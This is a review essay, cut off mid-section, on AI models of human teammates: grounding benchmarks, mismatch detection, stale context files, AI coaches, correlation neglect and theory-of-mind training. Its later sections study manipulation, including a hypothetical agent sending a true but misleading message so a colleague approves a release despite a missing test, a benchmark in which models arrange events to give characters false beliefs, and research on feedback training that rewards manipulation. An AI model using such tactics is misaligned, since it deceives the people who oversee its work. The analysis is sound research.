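The smaller of the two trained models, with 4 billion parameters, scored 84% on predicting how followers perceived their partner's intent, well above the base rate. This suggests that training on people's own reports can help a lot. But the test covered only six followers, and the researchers chose test sessions whose mix of labels resembled the training sessions, so some of the 84% may come from learning how often followers choose each label. The larger model scored only 77% to 78% on the same question, and the smaller one scored only 40% to 47% for guides.

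If the labels capture what drives people's behaviour, knowing them should make the next action easier to predict, and they did help slightly. When the guide could see the drawing, GPT-5.5 predicted what kind of action a follower would take next 56% of the time without the person's actual labels and 58% with them. Claude improved from 47% to 51%. But Claude reached 60% when it used labels it had guessed itself, and 56% when it simply reasoned before answering. The extra reasoning may have helped more than accurate information about the person.

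All of these predictions concern one human's thoughts about another. The models read the sessions without taking part, so they couldn't ask questions. An AI teammate could, but it would also have to notice when it needed to.

### How people build common ground

*Common ground* is what the parties to a conversation know, and know that they share. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called the process of establishing it *grounding*. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, divide it into four kinds of move. Suppose two people are assembling a pattern from coloured pieces, and only one of them can see what it should look like:

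- **Presentation:** she tells him to put the red piece at the top.
- **Clarification:** he has two red pieces, so he asks which one she means.
- **Repair:** she says it's the one with three stripes.
- **Acceptance:** he puts it in place and asks what comes next.

Experiments since the 1960s have found that pairs use fewer words as they settle on names for things, so a phrase like "the striped one" may eventually be enough. They only need to understand each other well enough for what they are doing. It often takes less effort to give a rough description and answer a question about it than to work out a perfect one beforehand.

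*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the rate of communication breakdown in spontaneous talk between two people at 3% to 6%. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research which found that language models make far fewer grounding moves, which help prevent or fix misunderstandings, than people do, and tend to proceed as if common ground already existed. Corti and Gillespie (2016), cited by Poelitz and colleagues, found that people were less willing to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI.

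### The common-ground benchmark

Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. In each puzzle, a "helper" sees a target pattern of four pieces, and a "worker" has 24 pieces to choose from, many of them similar. Each person-AI pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, which used the same few pieces in different arrangements. The AI was the helper for half the people and the worker for the other half. In half the pairs, the helper could see the worker's board.

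Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the board than when the helper had to rely on what the worker wrote. Earlier studies found that human pairs make up for a hidden board by describing things in more detail, asking more questions and checking more often. When the board was hidden, pairs with GPT-4.1 wrote about as much as those who shared a view, and AI workers and human helpers made fewer clarifications and repairs. They mostly accepted what the other had said. They also didn't get more accurate from one puzzle to the next, although the same pieces kept reappearing.

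The conversations help explain this. In one, a person asked the AI helper whether the last piece was right. The AI replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece without asking the person to describe what they had placed. In another, a person told the AI worker to rotate a piece, then had to repeat the correction when the piece came up again in the next puzzle, because the AI had not carried over what it had learned about the person's meaning.

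People adapted to the AI more than it adapted to them. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by their ID numbers in its software, and some people started doing the same, with messages like "put ID0 on 0,0". This made their instructions clearer, but they had to remember the numbers or ask for a list. Earlier research on human-machine teams described the same one-sided adaptation.

Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and the comparison with human pairs comes from older experiments, not from people doing this version of the task. The researchers also stress that the results apply only to GPT-4.1, but other models have related problems. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) uses recordings of the original Map Task to test whether models can tell if a guide and a follower understand a phrase the same way, and finds that some models overestimate how much understanding the two share.

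Models also fail to establish common ground with copies of themselves. In *The Collaboration Gap*, most of the 32 models tested were worse at solving a maze when paired with a copy, each seeing only half of the map, than when working alone. In one case, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. Across a large sample of conversations, pairs that did more to agree on details such as the starting point tended to get further through the maze.

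### Doubts that the partner never hears about

An AI that doesn't ask for clarification might fail to detect its own uncertainty, or it might detect it and not report it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, investigated this with the recorded puzzles in which the helper couldn't see the board. They asked GPT-4.1 separately to estimate how likely it was that the helper meant each piece.

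GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time and, on average, gave its chosen piece a 55% chance of being right, so its estimate of its overall accuracy was realistic. But it was much worse at telling which placements were wrong. Given one correct and one wrong placement, it assigned the higher probability to the correct one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers then varied the instructions and the pieces, and also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When instructions got vaguer, the models made more mistakes and appropriately reported more uncertainty. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the reported uncertainty. The models often switched to a lookalike and reported almost as much confidence in it as they had in the right piece.

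The models seldom asked the helper for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The lowest of these rates is within the 3% to 6% reported for everyday conversation, but it is far too low for an AI that gets nearly half of its placements wrong. GPT-5 asked more often when there was a mistake to prevent, on 22% of the turns where the original worker had placed the wrong piece compared with 11% of the others.

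To test whether people notice these mistakes, the researchers showed recorded turns to 210 people, who chose to accept each placement or do something about it. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
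| The description, with doubt expressed about some of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt expressed whenever the AI reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the worker's board | 65% | 30% |

People couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones using the AI's original messages. Adding about five words to describe what the AI had done let them catch many more mistakes without rejecting more correct placements. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add them, but a real AI wouldn't have those answers. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty instead, people rejected many more correct placements and caught only a few more wrong ones than with the description alone. An AI can therefore help its partner by saying exactly what it has done, but to know when to express doubt,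 it needs a better sense of when it has misunderstood.

*The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) finds that some practitioners already work around this problem by giving the AI smaller tasks with fixed formats, asking it to restate its assumptions, and setting up ways to undo its work.

### Detecting mismatches in a team's conversation

An AI could also listen to a team and point out when its members have different pictures of the situation. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, distinguish four kinds of mismatch:

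- **Belief contradiction:** one person thinks that part of a building is about to collapse, and another thinks it will stand for hours.
- **Omission:** a specialist knows that a chemical spill requires protective gear, but this is missing from the team leader's picture of the situation.
- **False belief:** a navigator thinks the missing hikers are three miles north, when they are three miles south.
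- **Unsupported belief:** a searcher reports a tapping sound that nobody can confirm or rule out.

Twenty pairs of people played a video game to test the framework. In each pair, one player had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far, and the other had strong binoculars but no descriptions, so they had to talk. A system based on a language model checked the transcripts of four eight-minute levels per pair and flagged 1,447 mismatches, about 18 per level. Most were omissions, while false beliefs and unsupported beliefs were rare.

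The researchers also tried to predict how many mismatches each pair would have in the last level by averaging the pair's counts from the first three. The predictions correlated with the actual numbers at 0.56. But as Kowalyshyn and Scheutz point out, the same correlation could appear just because some pairs always have more mismatches than others. It doesn't show that early mismatches cause later ones, and it can't be used to predict which belief is about to go wrong.

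It is also unclear how many of the 1,447 mismatches were real, because nobody asked the players what they believed. The system infers an omission by comparing what someone's role suggests they should know with what they have said, but people don't say everything they know. To validate the system, the researchers compared two pairs' success at identifying targets. The pair with fewer mismatches got 8 points out of 19 and the other got 5, which is far too little evidence to show that mismatches reduce performance. Some omissions are harmless between teammates with different jobs. The four categories seem useful for deciding what to look for, but the system still needs to be tested against people's own reports, like those in ALMANAC.

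### When the files stay the same and the work moves on

The Map Task sessions averaged about 28 minutes. When people and AI agents work together for weeks or months, they can't rely on one conversation, so they store goals, plans and notes in shared files. Based on three cases from 2026, Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that these files can persist while their meaning for the team changes.

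A scientific team kept its notes, data definitions and specifications in a repository shared by people and agents. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But much of the discussion that settled such disagreements took place around the screen and never reached the agent. People who handed over an agent's work often passed on the results without the reasons behind them.

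A machine-learning research team planned its work in quarterly and two-week cycles. Between meetings, members thought they were pursuing the same objective but differed slightly on priorities or what would count as success. Agents made this worse because they produced more code and analysis than any one person could follow and had no way to check it against what the team wanted.

The researchers' own team built a repository called the Assembly, with goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts. Its agents consulted the goals and specifications first. These often stayed the same when the team changed its mind in meetings, so an agent could follow a goal that the team no longer had.

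Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle. A team *builds* enough shared understanding to start, for example by answering an agent's questions. People and agents *act* on it, and their actions change the situation. Their interpretations then *drift* apart, which can be harmless or even useful until the differences lead to incompatible actions. The team then has to *rebuild* its understanding, as the machine-learning team did at its meetings. The researchers suggest that AI systems should prompt people to rebuild it before steps that would be hard to reverse, and when one person hands work to another.

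This is a plausible account of how an AI's model of a team goes out of date, but the evidence for it is thin. The interviews and observations involved few people, one of the teams was the researchers' own, and nobody has yet tested the framework on new cases. The study also didn't measure how accurately any agent understood its teammates.

### Do context files help?

To support their view that stored information isn't enough, Lindley and colleagues cite an experiment on *context files*, which developers write to tell coding agents about a project and its rules. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without these files on 300 tasks from an established benchmark and 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written such files.

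Context files did not generally improve success. Compared with having no file, files the agents generated lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, while files developers wrote raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%.

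The agents acted on the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But this extra work didn't solve many more problems, and project overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

The experiment shows that giving an agent more context can be useless even when the agent follows it. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the agents worked alone on separate tasks and Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test whether outdated information caused the result. A file can also be useful in ways that a success rate doesn't measure, such as getting an agent to follow a team's conventions.

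*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check of 356 projects, which found that 23% had context files referring to code that had since changed or been removed. Agents tend to rely on such outdated files. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* describes earlier experiments in which researchers made an instruction conflict with the code, and agents followed the instruction.

An agent can be out of date about something it read only minutes earlier. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent working on an online shop reads in a file that orders of 100 or more get free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without telling it. When asked about an order of 60, the agent says the order doesn't qualify, although it could have found the right answer by reopening the file.

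It's harder to check whether a person has changed, because there may be no record of the change to look up. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models can track such changes, using simulated users whose preferences change over six months of conversation. The user mentions a life event, such as a new job or a move, but doesn't say what they now prefer. The researchers based the rate of preference change on 83,024 ratings they collected from 160 real people over 13 weeks.

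The best of 25 leading models chose the user's current preference 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong, they picked the old preference more often than if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations, so their errors didn't come from failing to find the information. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. An assistant could often get that information from a real user by asking whether the old preference still holds.

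## What teams gain when the AI acts on its model

A correct guess about a teammate helps the team only if the AI acts on it, for example by sending a warning or rewriting an answer. A message based on a correct guess can still come too late or tell people what they already know. An action can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the guess, just as agents may score well in cooperative games without modeling their teammates accurately.

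### Advice to rescue teams

The AI systems in the earlier study only made predictions about rescue teams in Minecraft, and they were less accurate than human observers. In the third ASIST study, each team of three people had one of six AI advisers, which could send text messages to one player, two players or the whole team. The advisers saw every action and each player's field of view, but were not told in advance where the victims were. They also had the players' answers to surveys on gaming experience, sense of direction and skill at reading emotions from people's eyes.

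Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages by content and compared the mix each team received with that team's results in the second mission. The table covers the three kinds of message they analysed, about 40% of all messages.

| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork." | 30.2% | −0.24 |
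| Mission status | "There are 3 minutes left." | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Information | "Blue, there is a victim nearby that can be moved" | 3.2% | 0.32 |

Teams scored higher when more of their messages contained information and lower when more of them contained encouragement. These correlations are modest, and the strongest explains about 10% of the differences in score.

The encouragement itself may not have done the damage. Encouragement made up a larger share of the messages in teams that received a lot of them, so it may just be a sign that the adviser sent too many messages. In one 15-minute mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and congratulated the team on adapting its behaviour 11 times. Good play may also have caused some of the useful messages, since an adviser can report that five stabilised victims are waiting for transport only if the team has already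 stabilised five. Because every team had an adviser, the study can't show whether having one helped.

Some of the messages came at a useful moment, as when, near the end of a mission, an adviser told a team to move the victims it had found instead of looking for more. Others came after the fact, such as "You just missed marking that last room." Williams and colleagues attribute the better results partly to good timing, but their correlations are based only on the mix of messages, not on when each one arrived.

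Most of the helpful examples also needed very little knowledge of the players, because they relied on facts about the mission, such as the time left and the number of victims waiting. One adviser did suggest that a player tell the others about a shortcut, but began with "If our teammates do not yet know", which left the player to work out who knew what.

### A coach that decides whether to interrupt

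Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger evidence from a randomised trial of Socratic, an AI coach. Like the program for simulated heart surgery, Socratic looks for teammates whose plans don't match, but it also decides whether the mismatch is worth an interruption.

The researchers tested it on two tasks. In the first, a person and a robot load three heavy boxes into a truck. It takes both of them to lift a box, they can't talk, and neither can see the whole floor. They can take the boxes in any order as long as they both go to the same one. Their score is 150 minus the number of time steps they need. In the second task, a police car and a fire truck have 30 time steps to save seven flood victims. Either vehicle can save three of the victims alone, but the other four are in a shopping mall that neither can reach until they repair a bridge together.

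To learn how people behave in these tasks, the researchers had 40 people play with the robot and click on the place they meant to go next. The program learned from these recordings how someone with a given destination moves, and when people change their minds. During a game, it infers each player's destination from their movements. It then estimates how the team will score if everyone carries on, and how it would score with the best shared plan. It interrupts only if:

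score with the best shared plan − score with the current plans > cost of interrupting + safety margin

In the box task, the coach interrupts only when the expected gain is more than 6, which is the 1 time step an interruption takes plus a margin of 5. Suppose the person is heading for box 1 and the robot for box 2. If the coach expects 74 points from these plans and 82 if both go to box 2, the gain is 8, so it pauses the game and recommends box 2. If the expected gain were 4, it would not interrupt. In the flood task, there is no penalty for interrupting, and the margin is a tenth of a victim.

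Thirty people played with the coach and thirty without it, each with a robot teammate. The coach raised the average score for the boxes from 78.6 to 90.8, after deducting a point for each interruption, and the average number of flood victims saved from 5.3 to 6.1. These gains, about 0.74 and 0.50 standard deviations, are fairly large for an average of 3.9 interruptions in one task and 2.3 in the other. Scores for the boxes also varied much less with the coach, so it may have helped mainly by preventing very bad games.

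These results are probably less certain than the reported p-values suggest. The researchers seem to have counted each person's three games as if different people had played them. The p-values, below 0.001 for the boxes and 0.01 for the flood, are hard to get from 30 people per group but easy to get from 90 games.

More importantly, the trial doesn't show whether the coach needed its model of people at all. The coach could see the whole floor and was the only channel between two teammates who couldn't talk, so a much simpler coach that announced "box 1 first" at the start of every game might have done nearly as well. The trial didn't include one. Seo and colleagues did check the learned model by giving simulated people a destination and counting how often they completed the job there within 20 steps. The simulated people succeeded 79% of the time with the boxes and 58% in the flood. This measures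 how well the program imitates someone with a given destination, not how well it infers where a real player is going.

### When advice repeats what the person already knows

Error-free advice can also make a decision worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already accounts for key test results.

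Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before any evidence comes in. A test result favours the disease by 3 to 1, but the doctor's bedside observations count against it by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 3 to 5, or a probability of about 38%, so the doctor should lean towards "no disease". An AI that has seen only the test result reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour. A doctor who treats this report as new evidence counts the test twice, a mistake called *correlation neglect*. The doctor then gets odds of 9 to 5, or about 64%, and wrongly leans towards "disease".

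The same researchers developed the idea further in a study that MIT announced on 30 November 2026. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when an AI will help a person and when it will hurt. Apart from how much evidence the person and the AI each have, the answer depends on two numbers. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. *Trust*, β, is the weight that the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight. Someone who ignores the overlap completely will reach this conclusion:

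combined evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

Evidence here means the logarithm of the odds, so adding evidence is the same as multiplying odds in the doctor's case. Kong and colleagues prove that a weak AI makes such a person less accurate whenever λ is greater than 1 − β/2. With full trust, this happens whenever the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. The AI starts to help only once the ratio of its evidence to the person's reaches (β + 2λ − 2)/β.

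One of the cases the paper plots has full trust and an overlap of 0.9, which puts this threshold at 0.8. Suppose a doctor has 100 equally informative pieces of evidence, enough to be right 76.0% of the time alone. The formulas then give these accuracies for three AIs of different strength:

| Pieces of evidence the AI has | Of these, new to the doctor | AI alone | Doctor who ignores the overlap | Doctor who allows for the overlap |
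|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 69.1% | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| 110 | 11 | 77.1% | 76.9% | 77.2% |

The first AI makes the doctor slightly less accurate, although it has five pieces of information that the doctor lacks. The second AI helps. The third is more accurate alone than with a doctor who ignores the overlap, so with such a doctor the most accurate choice would be to let the AI decide. A doctor who allows for the overlap does better with help from any of the three AIs.

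Some distrust can limit the damage. If the doctor gives the first AI half weight, accuracy recovers to 75.9%. But a doctor who distrusts a strong AI loses more of its benefit, so the best level of trust depends on the AI.

The harm in this example is small. Even if the doctor fully trusted an AI with no new evidence, the doctor's performance would fall by at most about 1.3 percentage points. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, which carries the MIT announcement, overstates the danger by saying that a team with a lot of overlap and a lot of correlation neglect will do worse than either member alone. In the paper's model, the team can do worse than its better member but never worse than both.

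Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, which records online workers answering questions about maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Help from the AI raised their accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and people gave the AI about 0.29 of the weight it deserved. The data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely. When people give the AI so little weight, a weak AI would do harm only if the overlap were above 0.86. ChatBench therefore doesn't test the prediction that a redundant AI makes people less accurate. An experiment with radiologists that Amin and colleagues cite fits that prediction better, since AI predictions made their diagnoses worse in some cases.

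In ChatBench, the main problem was that people trusted the AI too little. GPT-4o was right 88.4% of the time alone and 85.1% with a person. When the two disagreed, people went with GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements would have raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%. For Llama, the equivalent rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on each question, whereas people could also read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

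The researchers also recommend training AI to supply what people don't already know. To do this for a particular doctor, an AI would need accurate attribution, because it would have to identify which results the doctor had already considered. The researchers did not train such an AI, so its benefit is still a prediction of the theory.

### Predicting the reply before sending the answer

A writing assistant can use a model of its user to improve its own work, without advising the user on their decisions. Zeng, Das and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict how a user would react to its work and to fix the problems before the user saw them (*Collaborative Theory of Mind*, October 2026).

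At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, start a draft or submit the last draft it has shown. If it starts a draft, it writes a version, predicts the user's reply and checks whether the user sounds satisfied. If not, it revises the draft and predicts again, up to a limit. The user sees only the last version. In the paper's example, an ordinary model answers a request at once with a long draft, and the user has to correct it twice. The trained assistant first asks what tone the user wants. It then predicts that the user will find one section weak and rewrites that section, and the user accepts the first draft they see.

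During training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the user. After each conversation, it generated the replies it would have given to drafts the assistant discarded. The assistant learned to predict both the actual and the hypothetical replies, using a score similar to cross-entropy. It also received a reward for doing the task well, minus a small penalty for taking up the user's time.

In maths, coding and writing, the method scored higher than every alternative the researchers tried. It solved 79.6% of the maths problems, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained a version with the same cycle of drafting and revising but no training in prediction. Adding the prediction training improved the results in every comparison, so the cycle alone can't explain the whole gain. It also reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and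 17% in writing.

The assistant's predictions became more accurate with training, and more accurate predictions went with larger improvements from revision. Most studies of teamwork don't measure this kind of link between prediction and results. Part of the link may have another explanation, though. The simulated user had reference information about each task, so its replies to the discarded drafts also gave the assistant feedback on what a good answer looks like.

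Language models ask people for clarification too rarely, as the puzzle experiments with GPT-4.1 showed. But when Zeng and colleagues encouraged the assistant to ask more questions, its scores went down in all three kinds of task. Each question takes up one of the user's turns, and presumably many of the extra questions didn't help enough to justify that.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The assistant and its user came from the same family of models, so they may have predicted each other more easily than they would predict a person. A real user might object to a draft for reasons that Qwen3-32B would not give, or accept it without reading it.

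### Better at stories, no better at the job

Training a model to understand minds in general has been less successful. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (May 2026), Gong, Chen and colleagues tested whether four published methods that raise language models' scores on theory-of-mind stories also make the models more useful. Two of the methods add instructions, such as telling the model to take the other person's perspective. The other two train the model further on stories, which the researchers rewrote in the first person to make them more like a conversation. They applied the methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, but couldn't use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o.

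None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on tasks with a definite goal, which were answering ChatBench questions, writing code and editing documents with simulated users. On ChatBench, GPT-4o scored 83.2% without any method and 83.4% with the best one. Every method lowered Llama's overall score, by up to 1.8 points. One lowered its physics score by 6.6 points, the only significant change in any single subject.

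The results were better for emotional support. On a set of counselling conversations, both kinds of added instructions significantly improved GPT-4o's overall score, and one of them also significantly improved Llama's. The gains were small, at most 0.21 points on an overall score of about 7.5. Further training on stories significantly lowered Llama's scores for ethics.

Gong and colleagues conclude that the improvements were often too subtle for users to perceive. They recruited 100 participants, who each chose a problem that meant something to them, such as a crisis at work, and talked about it over three rounds. In each round, participants ranked anonymous replies from different versions of the same model. They judged only emotional support, so the results for coding and maths come entirely from simulated users.

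Both models are now old, and newer ones might benefit more or have less room to improve. Training probably explains more of the difference from Zeng and colleagues' results. They trained their assistant to predict replies to its own drafts, on the same kind of task they later tested, and rewarded it for the finished work. Gong and colleagues' methods taught a model about characters such as Sally but didn't train it to apply this when working on somebody's code.

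Newer models still sometimes fail to use what they have noticed. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which tested models such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, describes two ways an agent can fail its team. Sometimes the agent never mentioned the problem in front of it, such as a teammate who quietly needed help. Other times it identified the problem but still went along with what its teammate was pushing for. A better model of people might fix the first failure but not the second.

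### What people know about the AI

How well people understand an AI also limits how much it can help them. Bansal and colleagues (2019), whose work Amin and colleagues discuss, found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team less accurate, because people rely on the AI too much. For example, a doctor may have learned to trust the old version on chest scans. If the new version is better overall but worse at chest scans, the doctor will keep accepting its answers on them even though it now makes more mistakes there.

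People can correct such habits only if they find out when the AI was wrong, and most experiments don't tell them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better one, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the review's 74 studies and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each decision.

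That feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice. Teams given explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than their better member, while teams given both did 0.30 better. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

This result is promising but tentative. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 of the 370 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, and the studies that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, warns in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot can explain itself at length but its answers may be wrong,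 so people need another source to learn whether it was right.

### Effects on the other people in the team

An AI that improves one person's work can also change how teammates treat one another. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, report two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI affected how people talked to each other, what they paid attention to, their shared mental models and their social cohesion. An AI may therefore be modelling teammates whose behaviour it has already changed.

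In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nixon, Choi and colleagues found a more specific drawback. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), they had 33 groups of three discuss by text chat whether to send a rescue team up a mountain for a stranded climber. In 16 groups, one member was an AI running on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and instructed to behave like a fellow student. Midway through, everyone learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

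The AI wrote more than anyone else in every group it joined but contributed the least new information. The two students working with it responded less to each other than students in the other groups did, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status. These differences were present from the start of the discussion. The AI was a small model, and an AI that wrote less might have done less harm. Groups with an AI had two students instead of three, so some of the effect may come from having one fewer person to talk to. Adding groups of two students without an AI would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer students.

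## How a model of a person can be used to manipulate them

Suppose an AI agent has finished moving a company's customer records to a new system, and its colleague Priya has to approve the release. One test, which covers old accounts, never ran. The agent drafts three messages and predicts how Priya will respond to each. The probabilities here are invented.

| Message | Priya realises a test is missing | Priya approves today |
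|---|---|---|
| "The test for old accounts didn't run. Fixing it will take two hours." | 95% | 30% |
| "The move is finished. One test is outstanding, as listed below." | 60% | 65% |
| "The move is finished and 212 tests passed. The log is attached." | 10% | 90% |

If the agent's objective is for Priya to understand the situation, it reports the missing test at once, but if its objective is approval, it sends the message about the 212 tests, which is entirely true. It uses the same model of Priya in both cases. A more accurate model would help the agent with either objective, so Priya can't tell from accuracy alone whether the agent is using the model in her interest or against it.

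The agent could influence her in several ways:

- **Informing** gives Priya what she needs to judge for herself, whatever she then decides.
- **Persuading** aims at a particular decision, using reasons that she can examine.
- **Steering** changes what she does through the agent's own actions. For example, the agent might run the missing test first, so that approval is the only step left.
- **Manipulating** changes what she believes or chooses by bypassing or exploiting her judgement. For example, the agent might wait until six o'clock because it predicts that she won't open the log when she is tired.

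These can overlap, and the difference doesn't depend only on whether the agent tells the truth. A rough check is whether the influence would still work if Priya knew why the agent chose it. Running the test first would still work, but waiting until she is tired probably wouldn't.

### Steering a team towards better play

Steering a teammate can be benign. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) used two kinds of bonus to train Overcooked agents to steer their partners toward better ways of working together.

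The first bonus applies while groups of agents learn to play as teams. At each moment, the program works out which action would change the kitchen most, then makes two estimates of the probability that a teammate will take that action within the next few steps. One uses only the state of the kitchen, and the other also uses what the agent has just done. If the agent's move raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, the agent gets a bonus proportional to the difference of 0.2.

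The researchers then rate each of these teams from 0 to 1 by how well it scores, and train a network to recognise which team the current game resembles. If a game has a 30% chance of resembling a team rated 0.9 and a 70% chance of resembling one rated 0.4, its expected rating is 0.55. If the chances change to 60% and 40% a few steps later, the rating rises to 0.70, and the agent being trained earns a bonus for the increase.

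Here the ratings come from the game score, which everyone on the team shares. If the researchers had rated teams by how long the human kept playing, the same method would have trained agents to keep people in the game. Influence can also be useless when it is rewarded for its own sake. When Sheng and Paleja rewarded agents directly for handing items over, the agents could earn points by passing items back and forth without getting closer to finishing a soup.

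Thirty people then tried the agents in three kitchens. Ten worked alone with an agent, and twenty worked in pairs with an agent. The steering agent scored significantly higher than both comparison agents in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. With one person, in a kitchen that requires a long chain of handovers, it averaged 251 points, compared with 217 and 174 for the other two agents. With two people in Forced Coordination, it averaged 479, compared with 435 and 423. Steering seems to help most when a team can easily miss a good way of working. But each comparison involved only ten teams, and people still trusted the agents less than they trusted human teammates.

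### Planning what somebody else will believe

An agent can also steer people without saying anything false, by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An assistant might draw a user's attention to the latest flight data so that the user realises a friend's plane will be late. A company's agent might choose which documents to release so that journalists keep believing no new product is coming.

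To test this ability, the researchers reversed the Sally and Ann story. They told a language model what a character should end up believing and let it arrange the events, rather than asking it what the character believes. In one target outcome, Olivia is in the cafeteria and believes the laptop is in the break room, but it is actually in reception. The model couldn't talk to Olivia. It could only move people and objects, put things in containers and change an object's settings. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

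Of the 600 tasks, 440 required somebody to end up with a false belief, and some combined up to three targets or involved beliefs about beliefs. Forty people each did 15 of the same tasks by dragging characters and objects around a screen. The models also answered ordinary questions about stories in which the same beliefs had already formed. The table gives success rates for people and five of the six models.

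| | Producing only true beliefs | Producing false beliefs | Answering questions about the false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 55% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |

GPT-5 beat people only at producing false beliefs. True beliefs are easier to produce because a character often only has to be in the room, and even Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, managed that. To produce a false belief, the model has to keep someone from seeing the right thing at the right time. Three of the models could usually predict what a character would believe but failed most of the tasks that required them to produce a belief. GPT-5 was about equally good at both.

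Slater and colleagues consider it a good sign that every model did better with true beliefs than with false ones, since this makes honest influence easier than deception. I find this only slightly reassuring, because the gap was 34 percentage points for people but 8 for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, and all six models are more than a year old.

The task is also much simpler than deceiving a colleague. The characters go wherever the model sends them, notice everything in the room and don't get suspicious when someone keeps moving the laptop. The researchers told the models which beliefs to produce, so the results don't show whether a model would choose to deceive anyone.

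### How training can reward manipulation

A model may learn to manipulate people without being told to, if manipulation earns it better ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) with a small language model, Llama 3 8B. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly trained it to produce more of what users liked.

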